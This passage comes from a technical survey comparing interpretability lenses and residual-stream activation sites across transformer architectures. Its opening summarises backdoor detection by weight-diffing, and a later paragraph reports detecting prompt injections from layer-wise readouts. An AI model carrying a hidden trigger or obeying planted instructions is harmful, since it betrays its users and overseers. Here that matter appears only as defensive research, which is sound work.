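These biases don't average out over layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model. They turned the difference at each layer into a few directions, decoded these into tokens and noted how high a word naming the backdoor ranked. Compared with the logit lens, the J-lens improved the word's median rank over layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the ranking that combined all the layers,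 because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them. A refined version, the J++-lens, helped in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups with incoherent readouts.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) handles the problem by subtracting a control. It tests whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise by counting how often the relevant name reaches the top 100 tokens. It then subtracts the count for a control name and averages over a band of layers fixed in advance. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both names equally, provided the control is about as common a word as the target.

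### How the lenses compare at different depths

Gurnee and colleagues tested three lenses on prompts where Sonnet 4.5 has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one prompt, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The J-lens shows "color" early in the middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below 58% of the model's depth it gives only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards.

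They repeated this on six sets of prompts and counted how often the hidden concept reached the top of the readout at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six, beating the logit lens by a modest margin on two sets and a substantial one on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On multi-step questions, removing the concept's J-lens direction from the stream also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses. This is stronger evidence than the readout counts, because a lens could show the right word without having found the direction that the model uses.

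The count has a weakness for anyone comparing layers. It gives full credit to a lens that shows the concept at a single layer, so a high score doesn't mean that the lens works equally well at every depth. The agreement between lenses gives a better idea of that:

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | How the readouts compare |
|---|---|
| 0–33 percent | no two lenses agree, and all three are hard to interpret |
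| about 38–58 percent | the J-lens begins to show intermediate concepts, and the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| about 62–92 percent | the logit lens moves towards the J-lens, while the tuned lens remains different |
| last few layers | all three converge on the next token |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also places the J-lens's most informative range at about 38 to 92 percent of this model's depth. Readouts before that range are mostly noise and readouts after it are next-token predictions, so when a J-lens curve covers the whole model, a rise at either boundary can reflect the change in the kind of readout.

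*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, finds the comparison persuasive. Its author replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and prefers the J-lens to the logit lens in practice, partly because ten short prompts seem to be enough to fit one. The review attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage to counting effects on later tokens, since J-lenses restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

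### A failed replication on GPT-2

A 2026 attempt on GPT-2 failed to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. The author fitted J-lenses for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium and compared how highly each lens ranked the model's predicted next token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in Small and at 22 of 23 in Medium, where the one exception was a difference of a single rank. In Small, the token's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 with the logit lens but was in the thousands in early layers with the J-lens. A coding error is unlikely to be the cause, because the J-lens reproduced the logit lens exactly when its matrix was set to the identity, and its derivatives matched a numerical check to within one part in a million.

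However, this score is weak evidence for or against the original claim, because the J-lens isn't built to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also found that it was the worst of the three lenses at next-token prediction through most of Sonnet 4.5, and they regard this as a feature. Testing the claim directly would require looking for known intermediate concepts, which the replication did not do.

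The author also scored the lenses on tokens further ahead, where the J-lens should have had an advantage, and this result is harder to dismiss. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens's loss was 8 to 9 nats higher than the logit lens's at all five distances tested (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, and the logit lens's loss on tokens several places ahead is very unlikely to have been below 3. So the J-lens probably did worse than a uniform guess, which means that it put high confidence in wrong tokens.

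Large coordinates may be part of the reason. When the author kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in the J-lens's matrix, it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But the resulting readout almost ignored the prompt. Only nine different tokens ranked first over the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces, and the remaining entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier coordinates. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each fitting sequence improved the J-lens's average early rank from 8,320 to 408, which again suggests that a few atypical states had distorted the matrix.

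Token frequency also distorted the ranks. GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds a learned shift, which raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount at every layer. These amounts correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at 0.656. After the author subtracted them, the logit lens's rank at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Most of the logit lens's apparent success at layer 0 therefore came from the higher scores the shift gave common tokens. The logit lens still beat the J-lens at all 11 layers.

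Too little fitting data probably doesn't explain the failure. The author began with 30 sequences, against Anthropic's 1,000, but refitting on 150 changed almost nothing. On Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fitted on only 10 prompts beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts. The choice of model may matter more. The GPT-2 models used here date from 2019 and have 124 million and 355 million parameters, and Belrose and colleagues had noted that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. The replication doesn't contradict the result for Sonnet 4.5, but it shows that a J-lens can fail badly on a small model and that a rank score alone may not reveal why.

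### Are early layers empty, or does the lens fail there?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 arises either because the J-lens breaks down at that depth or because the stream there contains nothing the model could put into words. To look for a change in the model itself, they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at a threshold. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so something changes in the model at that depth. But a smooth mixture of two countries is still information about countries, so the experiment can't show that earlier layers are empty.

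Yan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to suspect the lens. A J-lens replaces the rest of the network, call it $f$, with the average of its derivatives. If the states $h$ follow a Gaussian distribution, that average is exactly the slope of the best linear fit:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\operatorname{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\operatorname{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

Errors remain in practice because real states aren't Gaussian and even the best linear fit misses curvature. For example, if the later blocks square a coordinate whose values are spread symmetrically around zero, the average derivative is zero. The J-lens would then show nothing, although the output depends entirely on that coordinate.

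In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller at layers closer to the target. The lens's accuracy therefore depends on depth, so a concept that seems to emerge gradually may already have been present in earlier layers, where the lens is less accurate.

The R-lens is meant to reduce such errors in early layers. Its developers suspected that the errors build up as backpropagation passes through many layers, so they simplified the backward pass. The R-lens treats the denominator of each norm and the nonlinear factor in the MLP's activation function as constants, and it splits the credit evenly where the MLP multiplies two branches. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the forward pass, the final norm and the unembedding stay the same, so the R-lens creates no new output space. But the R-lens changes the matrix, which is no longer an average of true derivatives.

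In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. The developers measured how often the hidden concept was in the top ten, averaged over layers, which is better for comparing depths than checking whether it appeared there at any layer. The R-lens scored no higher than the J-lens on the smallest models they tested, but it scored higher on all the others. Its advantage was greatest on the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters).

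Finding "Japan" at the "sushi" token in layer 2 could reflect little more than an association between the two words in the embedding. The developers' ablations, which removed the hidden concept's direction from the first half of the layers on 30 multi-step questions, are better evidence. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens's direction lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens's or the logit lens's. So at least some early layers hold usable content that the J-lens misses. The published J-lenses and R-lenses in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* cover models with 4 to 122 billion parameters. None of this evidence comes from Sonnet 4.5, where the first third of the model may still hold less content than the rest.

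### Each lens answers a different question

The logit lens shows what the model would output if it stopped at the point being read. The tuned lens estimates the final output, and the J-lens shows what a vector disposes the model to say, now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognise danger, therefore warns against reading J-lens output as a next-token prediction.

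Readouts from two lenses shouldn't be plotted as one curve, even if both lenses read the same site correctly, because the lenses measure different things. In the Mars example, a researcher might use the tuned lens in the middle layers, where the logit lens gives fragments, and switch to the logit lens in later layers. The combined series could then go from "red" to "Mars" and back to "red", as though the model had found the answer, dropped it and found it again. The apparent drop would come from the change of lens.

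Plotting a separate curve for each lens is a useful check on a conclusion. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can stand in for closed ones, replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses and plotted both on the same 100 prompts. The choice of lens made no significant difference to its results, although the paper calls this check exploratory because it used one random seed and only some of the layers.

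The simpler logit lens suits some questions better than the tuned lens. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* uses the logit lens rather than the tuned lens to measure how close each layer's state is to one from which the answer can be read directly. A tuned lens would compensate for the work of later layers, which the study aims to measure. The logit lens also applies the same function at every depth, so a change in its readout must come from the state. Drift in the coordinates then counts as part of the state's distance from a directly readable one, and blank readouts at early layers show that this distance is still large, not that the lens has failed.

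This choice limits what the curves can show. Family words become readable earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, but Phi-4 may just move its answer into output coordinates earlier, without computing the relationship any sooner. The curves also don't always peak at the last layer. On the longest chains of relationships, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 percent accuracy at intermediate layers and fell to 10 percent at the last, where its top token was often a run of underscores. The researchers suspect that the prompts lacked the chat format this model was trained on. They also copied states between runs to find out where the model combines information from different words, which a logit-lens curve can't show.

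## How do other transformer designs change the available activation sites?

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 share a block layout, so each site in one model has a counterpart in the other. Some widely studied models arrange the block differently, so the same site name may refer to a different vector in those models, or to none.

### Parallel blocks

GPT-J and EleutherAI's Pythia models run attention and the MLP side by side:

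```
resid_post = resid_pre + Attn(norm(resid_pre)) + MLP(norm(resid_pre))
```

In GPT-J, one normalised copy of the block's input feeds both sublayers, as Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. Pythia normalises the block's input separately for each sublayer. The block in both designs still has resid_pre, resid_post and the two sublayer outputs, but it has no resid_mid, because no part of the model receives the stream with attention's output added but without the MLP's.

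In a parallel block, a researcher can still compute resid_pre + attn_out, but resid_pre + mlp_out would be an equally good "middle". In block 2 of the three-block toy model, the stream enters as (3, 4), attention adds (3, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 3). If a parallel block had the same input and outputs, adding attention first would give (6, 4), with token A ahead, and adding the MLP first would give (3, 7), with token B ahead. Both orders end at (6, 7). A's brief lead is real in the sequential block in the sense that the MLP takes (6, 4) as its input. The MLP in the parallel block takes (3, 4) instead, so A's lead appears only if a researcher computes that intermediate sum.

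The tuned lenses for Pythia 12B read the stream at block boundaries, so the missing site doesn't affect them.

### Post-norm blocks

The older post-norm arrangement normalises the stream itself after each addition:

```
resid_mid  = norm1(resid_pre + Attn(resid_pre))
resid_post = norm2(resid_mid + MLP(resid_mid))
```

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives this equation next to the pre-norm one. BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, are post-norm.

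When a norm follows each addition, there are two vectors that "the stream after attention" could mean, the raw sum and its normalised version. Only the normalised one continues through the model. The stream is also no longer a plain sum of sublayer outputs, because every norm rescales the existing stream. Suppose the state is (3, 1), with coordinates A and B, and a sublayer adds (0, 4). The raw sum is (3, 5), so B is larger by 2. RMSNorm with gains of 1 shrinks the sum to about (0.73, 1.21), which reduces the difference to 0.49. If the next sublayer adds (1, 0), A becomes larger than B. Without the norm, B would still be larger, 5 to 4. Measuring an early sublayer's contribution to the final scores therefore requires following its output through every later norm.

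A logit lens also needs different final steps in post-norm models. In the original transformer, the last block's output goes straight to the unembedding, so adding a final norm would normalise it twice. BERT has a small trained layer between the last block and the unembedding, and a lens has to include that layer to reproduce the model's own output. Many lens studies avoid these complications by excluding post-norm models, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* does.

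### Blocks that normalise what a sublayer adds

Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have a norm on each side of the sublayer:

```
resid_mid  = resid_pre + norm2(Attn(norm1(resid_pre)))
resid_post = resid_mid + norm4(MLP(norm3(resid_mid)))
```

OLMo 2 keeps norm2 and norm4 but drops the other two, so its sublayers read the stream without normalising it first. Neither design normalises the stream between blocks, and both have resid_pre, resid_mid and resid_post. The sublayer outputs are the problem, because a hook on the attention module captures the vector before norm2, but the stream receives the vector after norm2.

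The attention module's output and the vector added to the stream can favour different tokens. Suppose the module returns (3, 4), where the coordinates are the scores for tokens A and B, and the gains in norm2 are 2 and 0.5. At the hook, B leads by 1. The norm divides by the RMS, about 3.54, and multiplies by the gains, so the stream receives (1.70, 0.57), which favours A by 1.13. Adding the hooked vector to resid_pre therefore gives the wrong value for resid_mid.

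The norm also cancels changes of scale. If a researcher halves the attention module's output to test how much the model depends on it, norm2 restores the original length, so the change has almost no effect. Halving the output of norm2 instead would halve the module's contribution.

Module names make this harder to spot. In Hugging Face's Transformers, all the models below have a module called `post_attention_layernorm`, and a hook on its input captures three different things:

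| Model | Input of `post_attention_layernorm` |
|---|---|
| Llama, Qwen2 | resid_mid |
| Pythia | resid_pre |
| Gemma 2, OLMo 2 | attention's output before normalisation |

Published readouts for this design include the logit-lens results for Gemma-2-2B and the J-lenses for Olmo 3 7B. The Olmo lenses read block outputs, so they avoid the ambiguity.

### Several streams per token

Hyper-connections, first proposed in 2024, replace the single stream with $n$ parallel ones. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), writes the update as

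$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l).$$

The matrix $X_l$ has one row per stream. The weights in $A_l$ combine the streams into a single vector of ordinary width, which the sublayer $F_l$ takes as its input. $C_l$ sets how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The model computes part of each of $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ from the current state, so they vary from token to token. The update happens once for attention and once for the MLP, so the pre, mid and post states still exist, but each is a set of $n$ vectors.

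*mHC* (2025) reports that free mixing made training unstable and introduces the manifold-constrained version, which requires the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use this version with four streams. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that uses a modified form of it, also with four streams.

A readout from such a model depends on which stream the researcher picks or how they merge the streams. Here is a toy state with two streams:

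| Vector | (A, B) | Leading token |
|---|---|---|
| stream 1 | (4, 1) | A by 3 |
| stream 2 | (0, 5) | B by 5 |
| mean of the two | (2, 3) | B by 1 |
| input of the next sublayer, with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | (3.6, 1.4) | A by 2.2 |

In a trained model, the streams do differ this much in direction. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the streams of the 43-block V4-Flash at all 86 sublayers on 512 text sequences. The four streams start as identical copies of the embedding, but from the second block on, the average cosine between two of them is about 0.40.

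Reading the same stream at every depth doesn't solve the problem, because the model relies on different streams at different depths. Streams 0 and 1 carry the most weight in 32 of 44 sublayer inputs in the first 22 blocks, while streams 2 and 3 do so in 36 of 42 in the remaining 21 blocks. A curve for stream 0 would therefore follow a vector that later sublayers mostly make little use of, and a concept that seems to fade might have moved to another stream. Reading only the dominant stream also loses information. When Zhao and colleagues restricted every sublayer input to its two most heavily weighted streams, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 12 percent.

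Similar streams aren't interchangeable either. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four constrained streams. They set two streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of them and measured how much of the damage to the output this undid. With streams 1 and 3 set to zero, restoring stream 3 undid 82 percent of the damage on average and restoring stream 1 only 67 percent, although the two had fairly similar representations.

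The mean is easier to justify than any single stream. Because the columns of $B_l$ sum to 1, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. Writing $\bar x_l$ for the mean of the streams and $\bar c_l$ for the average entry of $C_l$,

$$\bar x_{l+1}=\bar x_l+\bar c_l\,F_l(A_lX_l).$$

The mean is a running total, like an ordinary residual stream, except that a weight multiplies each sublayer's output. This is not true of the original hyper-connections, because their mixing matrices need not preserve the total. Even in the constrained version, the mean is usually not what the next sublayer reads or what the model turns into a prediction.

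vLLM's code for DeepSeek-V4 contains three different treatments of the same streams. For the intermediate states that draft models use, it takes the plain mean. For the model's own prediction, it applies a learned merge, with weights that depend on the state, followed by the final norm. For the model's built-in multi-token predictor, it keeps all four streams side by side. A logit lens on the mean will therefore not reproduce the model's prediction at the last block, which removes a useful check. Applying the learned merge at every depth restores the check, but the model only ever trained that merge on the final state. A hook on a block is no shortcut, since the block returns four separate pieces that a further function has to combine into the new streams.

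In the Transformers library, the documentation page *DeepSeek-V4* describes four streams throughout each block but lists the entries of `hidden_states` with the shape of a single stream, so users should check the actual shape. Four unmerged streams of 4096 coordinates each, when concatenated, are too wide for the unembedding and cause an error. A merged vector fits regardless of how the software merged the streams.

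Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has four branches but doesn't mix them, a design that *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) calls Gated Residual. Each branch accumulates past sublayer outputs, so a researcher can split what any block reads into exact contributions from earlier blocks. A gated read, which combines the branches and normalises them, replaces the block's usual norm. A sublayer's input is therefore a normalised merge of four branches, rather than a normalised copy of a single stream as in an ordinary model. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview also has four streams and doesn't mix them.

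Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly to models with several. Lens results for these models are rare. The R-lens developers tested V4-Flash, but their public collection has no lens for it. Repeating the result requires knowing how they handled the four streams. That choice could matter even more in future models. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams towards different objectives, and averaging the streams would blend them.

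### A common site and a common scale of depth

The block boundary is the safest site for comparing designs, because every design here has one. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) uses it to compare Pythia, which has parallel blocks, with Qwen2.5, which has sequential ones. The study gives a model two different prompts followed by the same text and measures how quickly the difference between the resulting states fades. In both families, it reads the stream after each block and before any norm. It then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over different texts, so that a model with larger activations doesn't appear to retain more of the prompt.

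In a post-norm model, the state at a block boundary has already been normalised. The raw sum before that norm isn't equivalent to a pre-norm state either, because earlier norms have rescaled its contents. Measures that depend on vector length are therefore not comparable between post-norm and pre-norm models. For a multi-stream model, researchers need to state both the site and how the streams were merged, for example "mean of the four streams after block 20".

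Models also differ in their number of blocks, so researchers usually convert depth to a fraction:

$$\text{relative depth}=\frac{\text{blocks completed}}{\text{total blocks}}.$$

Relative depth is the number of blocks completed divided by the total number of blocks, so the embedding is at 0 and the last block's output is at 1. If block outputs are indexed from 0, the numerator is the index plus one. A state in one model often has no exact match in a model with a different number of blocks. For example, the state after 8 of 12 blocks is at 0.667, and the nearest state in a 28-block model, after 19 blocks, is at 0.679.

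Using the fraction assumes that models spread their work over their blocks in similar proportions. Csordás and colleagues found evidence for this, but only in two models from the Qwen family. Blocks may also differ in kind within one model. In DeepSeek-V4, for example, a fixed table indexed by the input token determines by default which parts of the MLP run in the first three blocks, while in later blocks this depends on the current state.

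Vigneaux and colleagues trained a probe at each stream state to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. The probes worked best after attention in the eighth of 12 blocks in GPT-2 and after the eighth of 28 blocks in GPT-J, which shows how much the scale can matter.

| Measure of depth at the best state | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| blocks completed | 7.5 | 8 |
| fraction of the model | 0.63 | 0.29 |
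| sublayer steps in sequence | 15 | 8 |

GPT-2 and GPT-J peak after about the same number of blocks, but GPT-J peaks at less than half the relative depth. It also needs only about half as many steps by the count in the last row, which treats attention and the MLP as two steps when they run one after the other and as one when they run in parallel. GPT-2's best state is a resid_mid, which GPT-J lacks, but moving to either neighbouring boundary would change GPT-2's relative depth only to 0.58 or 0.67. The exact peaks are uncertain because Vigneaux and colleagues trained a single probe per state, and the models differ in size and training as well as in layout. Still, whether GPT-J represents grammar "earlier" than GPT-2 depends on which measure in the table is used.

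## Which activation site suits which research question?

Block boundaries are the safest site for comparing models, but the state at a boundary is a running total, so it can't show whether attention or the MLP caused a change. It also isn't quite the vector that the next sublayer processes.

| Research question | Site | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How does a prediction develop with depth? | block boundaries | each state contains everything computed so far, at steps of one block |
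| Did attention or the MLP change it? | resid_mid, together with resid_pre and resid_post | the state between the two additions separates them |
| What did one component write? | attn_out or mlp_out | the vector contains that component's addition and nothing else |
| What does the next sublayer receive? | norm1(resid_pre) or norm2(resid_mid) | the sublayer takes in this copy, with its gain and scale, and not the raw stream |

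### Following a prediction through depth

To find out when an answer appears, a researcher can read block outputs, which are always one attention sublayer and one MLP apart.

nostalgebraist used the original logit lens to see what GPT-2 "believes" after each step of processing, not how it updates that belief within a step. The plots in *interpreting GPT* therefore decode block outputs normalised without the learned gain. Without its gain and shift, every LayerNorm in a model does the same calculation, so it doesn't matter which one the researcher uses. However, the readout at the last block may not match the model's own prediction.

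In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) used stream states to try to detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take over the model's answer. For each multiple-choice question, they decoded one stream state per layer and recorded the probability of every answer option. A detector trained only on clean prompts then flagged unusual trajectories of these probabilities across layers. On five classification tasks, it rated a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random clean one 99.7 percent of the time with their trained lens, and at least 99.5 percent with the plain logit lens. The choice of lens mattered only on harder tasks. On one set of science questions, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained lens scored 80 percent by this measure and the logit lens 68 percent, where guessing would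 give 50.

### Separating attention from the MLP

The change in a readout from resid_pre to resid_mid comes from attention, and the change from resid_mid to resid_post comes from the MLP. Freezing the norm's denominator keeps its rescaling out of both measurements. This split identifies the sublayer that wrote a change, but not everything the change depended on. For example, attention might retrieve a fact that favours neither token A nor token B, and the MLP might then use that fact to favour A. The whole shift towards A would appear in the MLP's measurement, although it wouldn't have happened without attention.

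Interventions at the same three sites can reveal such a dependence. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors. Each vector had to improve a model's answers to maths problems from a single layer. They took the vector for the output of the second-to-last block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and inserted it at different points in the last block:

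- At the block's input, both sublayers can respond to the vector, and it has its full effect.
- After attention, it kept more than half of its gain in accuracy, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the last block's attention.
- After the MLP, it did about as well as a vector trained for the last layer, which can only act on the unembedding.

They traced the part that went through attention to the value vectors of a single head, which determine what the head passes on rather than which words it attends to. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector kept about 70 percent of its gain when inserted after attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

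A steering vector trained for one site can lose much of its effect at another, even if the second site is just as good for steering. When Sinii and colleagues trained a new vector at resid_mid of Qwen's last block, the model averaged 38.8 percent on six maths benchmarks, against 36.9 percent with the vector trained at the block's input. Testing resid_mid only with the vector moved from the block's input would have made it look like a much worse place to steer.

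Pettyjohn and colleagues also intervened at resid_mid, to help models with questions that require an intermediate fact. They ran one prompt that states the fact and one that leaves it out, subtracted the second state from the first, and added the difference to the run without the fact. On one dataset, this raised Llama-3-8B's probability of the right answer from 1.3 to 8.3 percent at the best layer and strength. They actually added the difference to attention's output, attn_out, which is equivalent to adding it to resid_mid because resid_mid is the sum of resid_pre and attn_out. Halving or replacing attn_out, however, would not be equivalent to doing the same to resid_mid.

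They confirmed they had the right site by adding the difference once, at normal strength, in the last block. This makes resid_mid at the last token exactly the same as in the prompt with the fact. Only the MLP is left to run, and it processes each position separately, so the output should also be the same as for that prompt. The outputs matched to within half a percent in all three models they tested.

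Mid-block states can also be worth reading for their own sake. Vigneaux and colleagues trained their grammar probes on both mid-block and boundary states in BERT, ModernBERT and GPT-2, and the best probe for each model was at a mid-block state. This would happen one time in eight if both kinds of state were equally good, so the result justifies including resid_mid in a search but little more.

### Reading what one component wrote

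A sublayer output can show information that hardly affects the model's answer. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a post from July 2023, applies the logit lens to four vectors in each block: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after each is added. A 2021 notebook by nostalgebraist had already explored the contributions of the two sublayers in models with up to 2.7 billion parameters.

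For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", words for "city" in other languages first appear in the residual stream at layer 11. "Berlin" appears at layer 19, and its probability rises from below 1 percent to 96 percent over layers 20 to 24. The attention output at layer 24 tends to contain countries and nationalities whatever the topic. After "My favorite dish to eat is", it decodes to cuisines such as Asian and Italian, although more generic answers rank higher in later layers. A researcher who read only the final prediction would have no reason to suspect that layer 24 handles countries. This evidence comes from a handful of prompts, so it suggests what the layer does but doesn't establish how consistently.

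Single sublayer outputs often decode to fragments. Tuomi gets clearer results by running two closely matched prompts, such as "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", and decoding the difference between their attention outputs or MLP outputs. Whatever the prompts share cancels, and the rest can show which sublayer added the distinction. But in five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the top-ten lists of decoded words for the same distinction overlapped by only 8 percent, so two models with different component readouts may still represent the same distinction.

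### One family of lenses for six sites

Trained lenses used to cover one kind of site each. The tuned lens reads the residual stream, and *Attention Lens* (2023) translates the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. OmniLens, which Pettyjohn and colleagues introduced in August 2026, uses one design for six sites in every layer, including the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP, and the block's output. Each site gets its own parameters, so each can be read with a lens trained on it.

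A tuned lens would be expensive at this density, because its matrix has $d^2$ entries for a stream of width $d$. OmniLens learns only a small correction to the identity:

$$A_{l,s}=I+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,U_{l,s}V_{l,s}.$$

The lens for layer $l$ and site $s$ has a matrix $U$ with $r$ columns, a matrix $V$ with $r$ rows, a fixed scale $\alpha$ and a constant vector. It takes $2dr+d$ parameters per site, where $d$ is the model's width. With the default $r=64$ and Llama-3-8B's width of 4096, six of these lenses need about 19 percent as many parameters as one tuned lens. The largest set trained has 482 lenses, for the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B.

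Training compares each lens's prediction with the model's final one, as for a tuned lens, but saves memory by scoring only some of the vocabulary. The least computationally demanding version scores only the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. A second version adds a random sample of the other tokens, weighted so that the training signal is correct on average. With 512 scored tokens in GPT-2 Small, the first version was slightly better at the last layer, with a divergence of 0.050 nats against 0.067 for the second. Over the first four layers it was much worse, at 1.63 nats against 1.06. A plot made with the first version would therefore exaggerate how far early layers are from the final prediction, even if every activation were read from the correct site. Pettyjohn and colleagues recommend the second version for comparisons across the whole model.

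The training goal also affects what a lens on mlp_out can show. The lens is trained to predict the model's final output from the MLP's output alone, so it can use any information in that vector that helps the prediction. Suppose an MLP adds a certain direction whenever a text is about France, but the direction itself doesn't raise the score of "Paris". A trained lens may still output "Paris" when that direction is present. The readout would then show what can be predicted from the MLP's output, not how much the MLP directly contributed to the answer. Multiplying mlp_out by the unembedding, with the gain and a frozen denominator, measures that direct contribution.

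Even this project contains a site mismatch. The full-size tuned lenses used as a reference for Llama-3-8B existed only for the residual stream, so Pettyjohn and colleagues decoded attention heads through the lens for the block's input, which they note is half a block off. The same head ranked first for toxic language under both the reference and OmniLens, but only three of the top five heads matched. The site mismatch may explain some of that disagreement.

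### Reading what the next sublayer receives

In a pre-norm model, attention and the MLP receive the residual stream only after it has been normalized. A reader of the Llama-2 post discovered this by passing embeddings directly into the first attention module. The results didn't match the post's until the reader added the input norm.

Recomputing a sublayer, or explaining why an attention head responded as it did, therefore requires the normalised copy. The choice between raw and normalised states matters less for a linear probe. Vigneaux and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 by training their grammar probes once on raw stream states and once on the same states after the next norm. They scored each probe by the share of grammatical links between words that it recovered.

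| | Raw states | Normalised states |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.7755 | 0.7741 |
| Where it occurs | checkpoint 16, after attention in the eighth block | checkpoint 15, at the input of attention in the eighth block |

Across all the states, the normalised version scored 0.0050 lower on average. The two versions differed by more than 0.015 only at the deepest states, where the norm of the raw stream gets much larger.

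The results are so close because training can build most of the norm into the probe. This probe multiplies the difference between two words' vectors by a matrix $B$ and uses the squared length of the result to estimate how many links separate the words. For two words with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$,

$$B\big(\text{LN}(x_i)-\text{LN}(x_j)\big)=BGP\left(\frac{x_i}{\sigma_i}-\frac{x_j}{\sigma_j}\right).$$

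Here LN is LayerNorm, $P$ is the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean, and $G$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. The learned shift has cancelled. If both words' states have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, a probe on the raw states can get identical results by using the matrix $BGP/\sigma$.

If the standard deviations differ, no fixed matrix can reproduce the distances between the normalized vectors. For example, RMSNorm with gains of 1 maps both (3, 1) and (6, 2) to (1.34, 0.45), so the distance between them becomes zero. A probe on the raw vectors could reproduce this only if its matrix mapped their difference, (3, 1), to zero. But (0, 2) and (3, 3) also differ by (3, 1), so the probe would give them a distance of zero too, although RMSNorm keeps them distinct.

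The same reasoning applies to a classifier that checks whether a weighted sum of coordinates exceeds a threshold. With RMSNorm and a threshold of zero, dividing a vector by its RMS can't change its classification. With any other threshold, a long vector and a short one in the same direction can be classified differently before the norm but not after it. Methods with nothing to fit, such as cosine similarity between two states, have no weights that can compensate for the gain, so the choice between raw and normalised vectors can matter more for them.

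Vigneaux and colleagues ran this comparison on only one small model. The best location shifted by half a block, but the scores differed by just 0.0014, so the shift probably doesn't mean anything.

### Choosing where to intervene

The Llama-2 post suggests using readouts to decide where to steer. In the Germany example, relevant English words first appear at layer 14. Mixing in the attention output for "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" at that layer made the model answer that the capital of Germany is Paris. The same mixture at layer 13 produced only a vague sentence about the most popular city in the world.

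Pettyjohn and colleagues found that this approach can fail when the choice is between sites and not just layers. They used their lenses to count toxic words at each of the six kinds of site, then subtracted a toxic direction where the count was highest and measured how toxic the model's text remained. They compared the results with an earlier method that intervenes only on attention heads. The clearest contrasts were:

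| Site | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Input of attention | 2.2 times the earlier method's reduction | almost no effect |
| Output of the block | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Output of the MLP | not among the two strongest | 3.1 times |

In Llama, the MLP outputs showed the least toxicity of any site, yet changing them reduced toxicity the most, by 34 percent. The MLP inputs showed a lot of toxicity, but subtracting the direction there made the text more toxic. This may be because the MLP's input reflects everything the stream has accumulated, so toxic words can be visible there regardless of which component wrote them.

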